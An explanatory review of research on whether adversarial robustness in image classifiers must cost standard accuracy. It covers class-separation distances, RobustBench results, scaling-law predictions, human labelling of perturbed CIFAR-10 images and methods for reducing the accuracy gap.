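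How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples in which every value is exactly +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each value by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so the classifier can undo the attack by rounding. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy, as it is for standard accuracy, although a linear classifier, which cannot round, still needs many more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network gave it close to the best robust accuracy of the time against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. CIFAR-10 photographs have no similarly simple fix. An adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

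Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. With the full datasets, it lowered standard accuracy, and larger perturbation budgets lowered it further. A plausible explanation is that many weak correlations in a small sample are coincidences, so a network does better to ignore them, while more of the weak correlations in a large sample are real. If so, the results fit the bugs account for small datasets and the features account for large ones.

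### Are image classes far enough apart?

An attacker can make images of two classes identical only if the images are close enough together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

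| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

They first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet and the house-number dataset. After this, the smallest distance between images of different classes in each dataset is more than twice the perturbation budget, so a perturbed image of one class cannot coincide with a perturbed image of another.

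Yang and colleagues then proved that if every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size r. The classifier measures the distance from an image to each class as a whole and picks the nearest. A perturbation of size r can move the image at most r away from its own class, so it stays at least r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

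This conclusion is too strong, because the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A sample from the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though, by the theorem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this distribution. Suppose it has 10,000 weak coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two examples nearly always differ by more than 4 in at least one coordinate, and this would hold for every pair in a sample of 50,000. The smallest distance would therefore be more than 40 times the budget of 0.1.

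The distance test compares individual examples, so it misses attacks that only need to reverse the small difference between the classes' averages. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier also requires the location of every possible image of each class. With only training images, one could label a new photograph by its nearest training image, but this works poorly.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible over the whole distribution. They also note that the toy dataset fails their condition in theory, because normally distributed values can be arbitrarily close together. Nobody can check that condition from a finite set of photographs, so the measurements rule out only the simplest reason for a trade-off, namely that images of different classes are nearly identical.

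Their experiments are better evidence that current training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, those figures fell to about 93% and 43.5%. The network therefore overfit much more than one with standard training, which classified 93.8% of test images correctly.

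They next tried dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. They combined it with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its output. On the house numbers, adding dropout raised one TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised another's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but its standard accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%.

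These improvements fit the bugs account, because a remedy for overfitting made the networks more robust without lowering their accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 network was still about nine points less accurate than one with standard training, so the experiment does not rule out that discarding useful patterns also lowers accuracy.

### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the early PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.1% standard accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy. By late 2020, the leading network had 91.1% standard accuracy and 65.9% robust accuracy.

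Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with networks that had standard training. The most robust network in each category was a version of MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues:

| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
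| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The newest network on the leaderboard in July 2026 was from 2024, so there may be better ones that nobody has submitted. These accuracies also apply only to small perturbations of a particular kind, and robustness to those did not make earlier networks robust to fog in images.

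Standard and robust accuracy have both risen since 2018, so a newer network can be both more robust and more accurate than an older one. But all the leading robust networks are still 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the best networks with standard training.

Part of this difference comes from comparing different architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared robust networks with standard ones of the same architecture, where accuracies were available. The robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 4.0 under the L2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

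Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. They use published accuracies from networks with different training procedures, and about a quarter of the robust networks for the CIFAR-10 L∞ test used extra data. If the standard networks did not have that data, the comparison would understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

The features account predicts that robustness will persistently reduce accuracy. But a persistent reduction also fits the bugs account if adversarial training removes bugs while causing overfitting, or if the networks are too small for the harder task. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find out whether the reduction disappears as networks and datasets grow.

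### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how much larger networks and datasets would help on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results with formulas such as

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

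N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and images. In the formula, B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resembled real ones, since better images reduced the loss.

The formulas suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of training data. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record-holding network, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best network used more computation and 500 million training images. It had 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time.

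They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic artificial images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The ceiling is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the experiments and assumes the same kind of network and training. Robustness can also improve without much more computation. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in the features of a trained network. The leading MeanSparse network has the same architecture and almost the same standard accuracy as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. If the networks are otherwise alike, the sensitivity that MeanSparse removed was of little use for ordinary images,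 which fits the bugs account.

The scaling results fit both accounts. More data reduces overfitting, but it also gives a network more chances to learn robust patterns that can replace fragile ones. The predicted ceiling alone does not show that the remaining errors come from useful non-robust features, since some of those errors occur on images that people also misclassify.

### Are people both accurate and robust?

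People are a common example of accuracy and robustness going together. We recognise a perturbed image of a pig as easily as the original, so a pig's visible features must be enough to identify it. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Ignoring this information may be part of why people are robust. Even if robust patterns are enough to classify every image perfectly, standard networks may still rely on fragile ones, and current training methods may not find robust patterns that work as well.

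The comparison also assumes that small perturbations never change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the perturbed images, then the originals. On average, they misclassified about 36% of the perturbed images. Their accuracy on these was about 25% lower than on the originals, so difficult photographs alone do not explain the errors.

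If people correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole perturbed test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted ceiling for networks, but it does not measure human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack on a different network would give a different figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four labellers (three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong class as the network. In the others, people could not clearly make out any object.

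Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. Three labellers from the research team are too few for precise estimates, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that they can be hard to recognise. But if the figures are even roughly right, the network still makes many mistakes that people do not.

The invalid images also weaken the argument from the distances between classes. CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, but a perturbation of 0.031 was sometimes enough to make a horse look like another animal. The altered picture did not closely resemble any image in the dataset. Distances between images in the dataset therefore overestimate how much an attacker has to change an image before people see something else.

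This result partly fits the features account, because the attack on a robust network altered patterns that people also use. But these patterns are visible, so the result is not evidence for predictive patterns that people cannot see. The result also means that the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. If a perturbed image of a horse looks like a deer to most people, a network that answers "deer" is still marked wrong.

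### Ways to reduce the cost

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Yatong Bai and colleagues, combines a robust network with a standard one. Its standard accuracy is 4.3 points below the best, the smallest gap among the robust CIFAR-10 entries under the L∞ budget. This fits the features account, since keeping a non-robust network preserves accuracy that a robust network alone tends to lose.

Another approach is to begin with standard training and switch to adversarial training later. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, report that this reaches similar or better robust accuracy sooner, improves standard accuracy, and reduces training computation by 8% to 25%. Part of the saving is automatic, because standard training doesn't compute perturbations. If an adversarial pass through the data takes nine times as much computation as a standard one, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for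 a ten-step attack, replacing 9% to 28% of the adversarial passes with standard ones would save 8% to 25%.

The 2019 features account inspired Wang and colleagues, but their results do not test it directly. They suggest that early standard training gives the network a good set of features, which adversarial training can then make robust. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features, and would be harder to explain if standard training produced mainly patterns that a robust network had to discard. But the early phase might help simply by making the later training more stable. Their mathematical argument does not settle this, because it assumes that the network's expected loss in the last round of training is no higher than its average over all rounds.

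A related method gradually increases the size of the perturbations during training. Wang and colleagues found that it often improved standard accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training, but did not consistently improve robust accuracy. The gain in standard accuracy suggests that ordinary adversarial training loses more accuracy than robustness requires. This is consistent with both the bugs account and a version of the features account in which the necessary loss is small.
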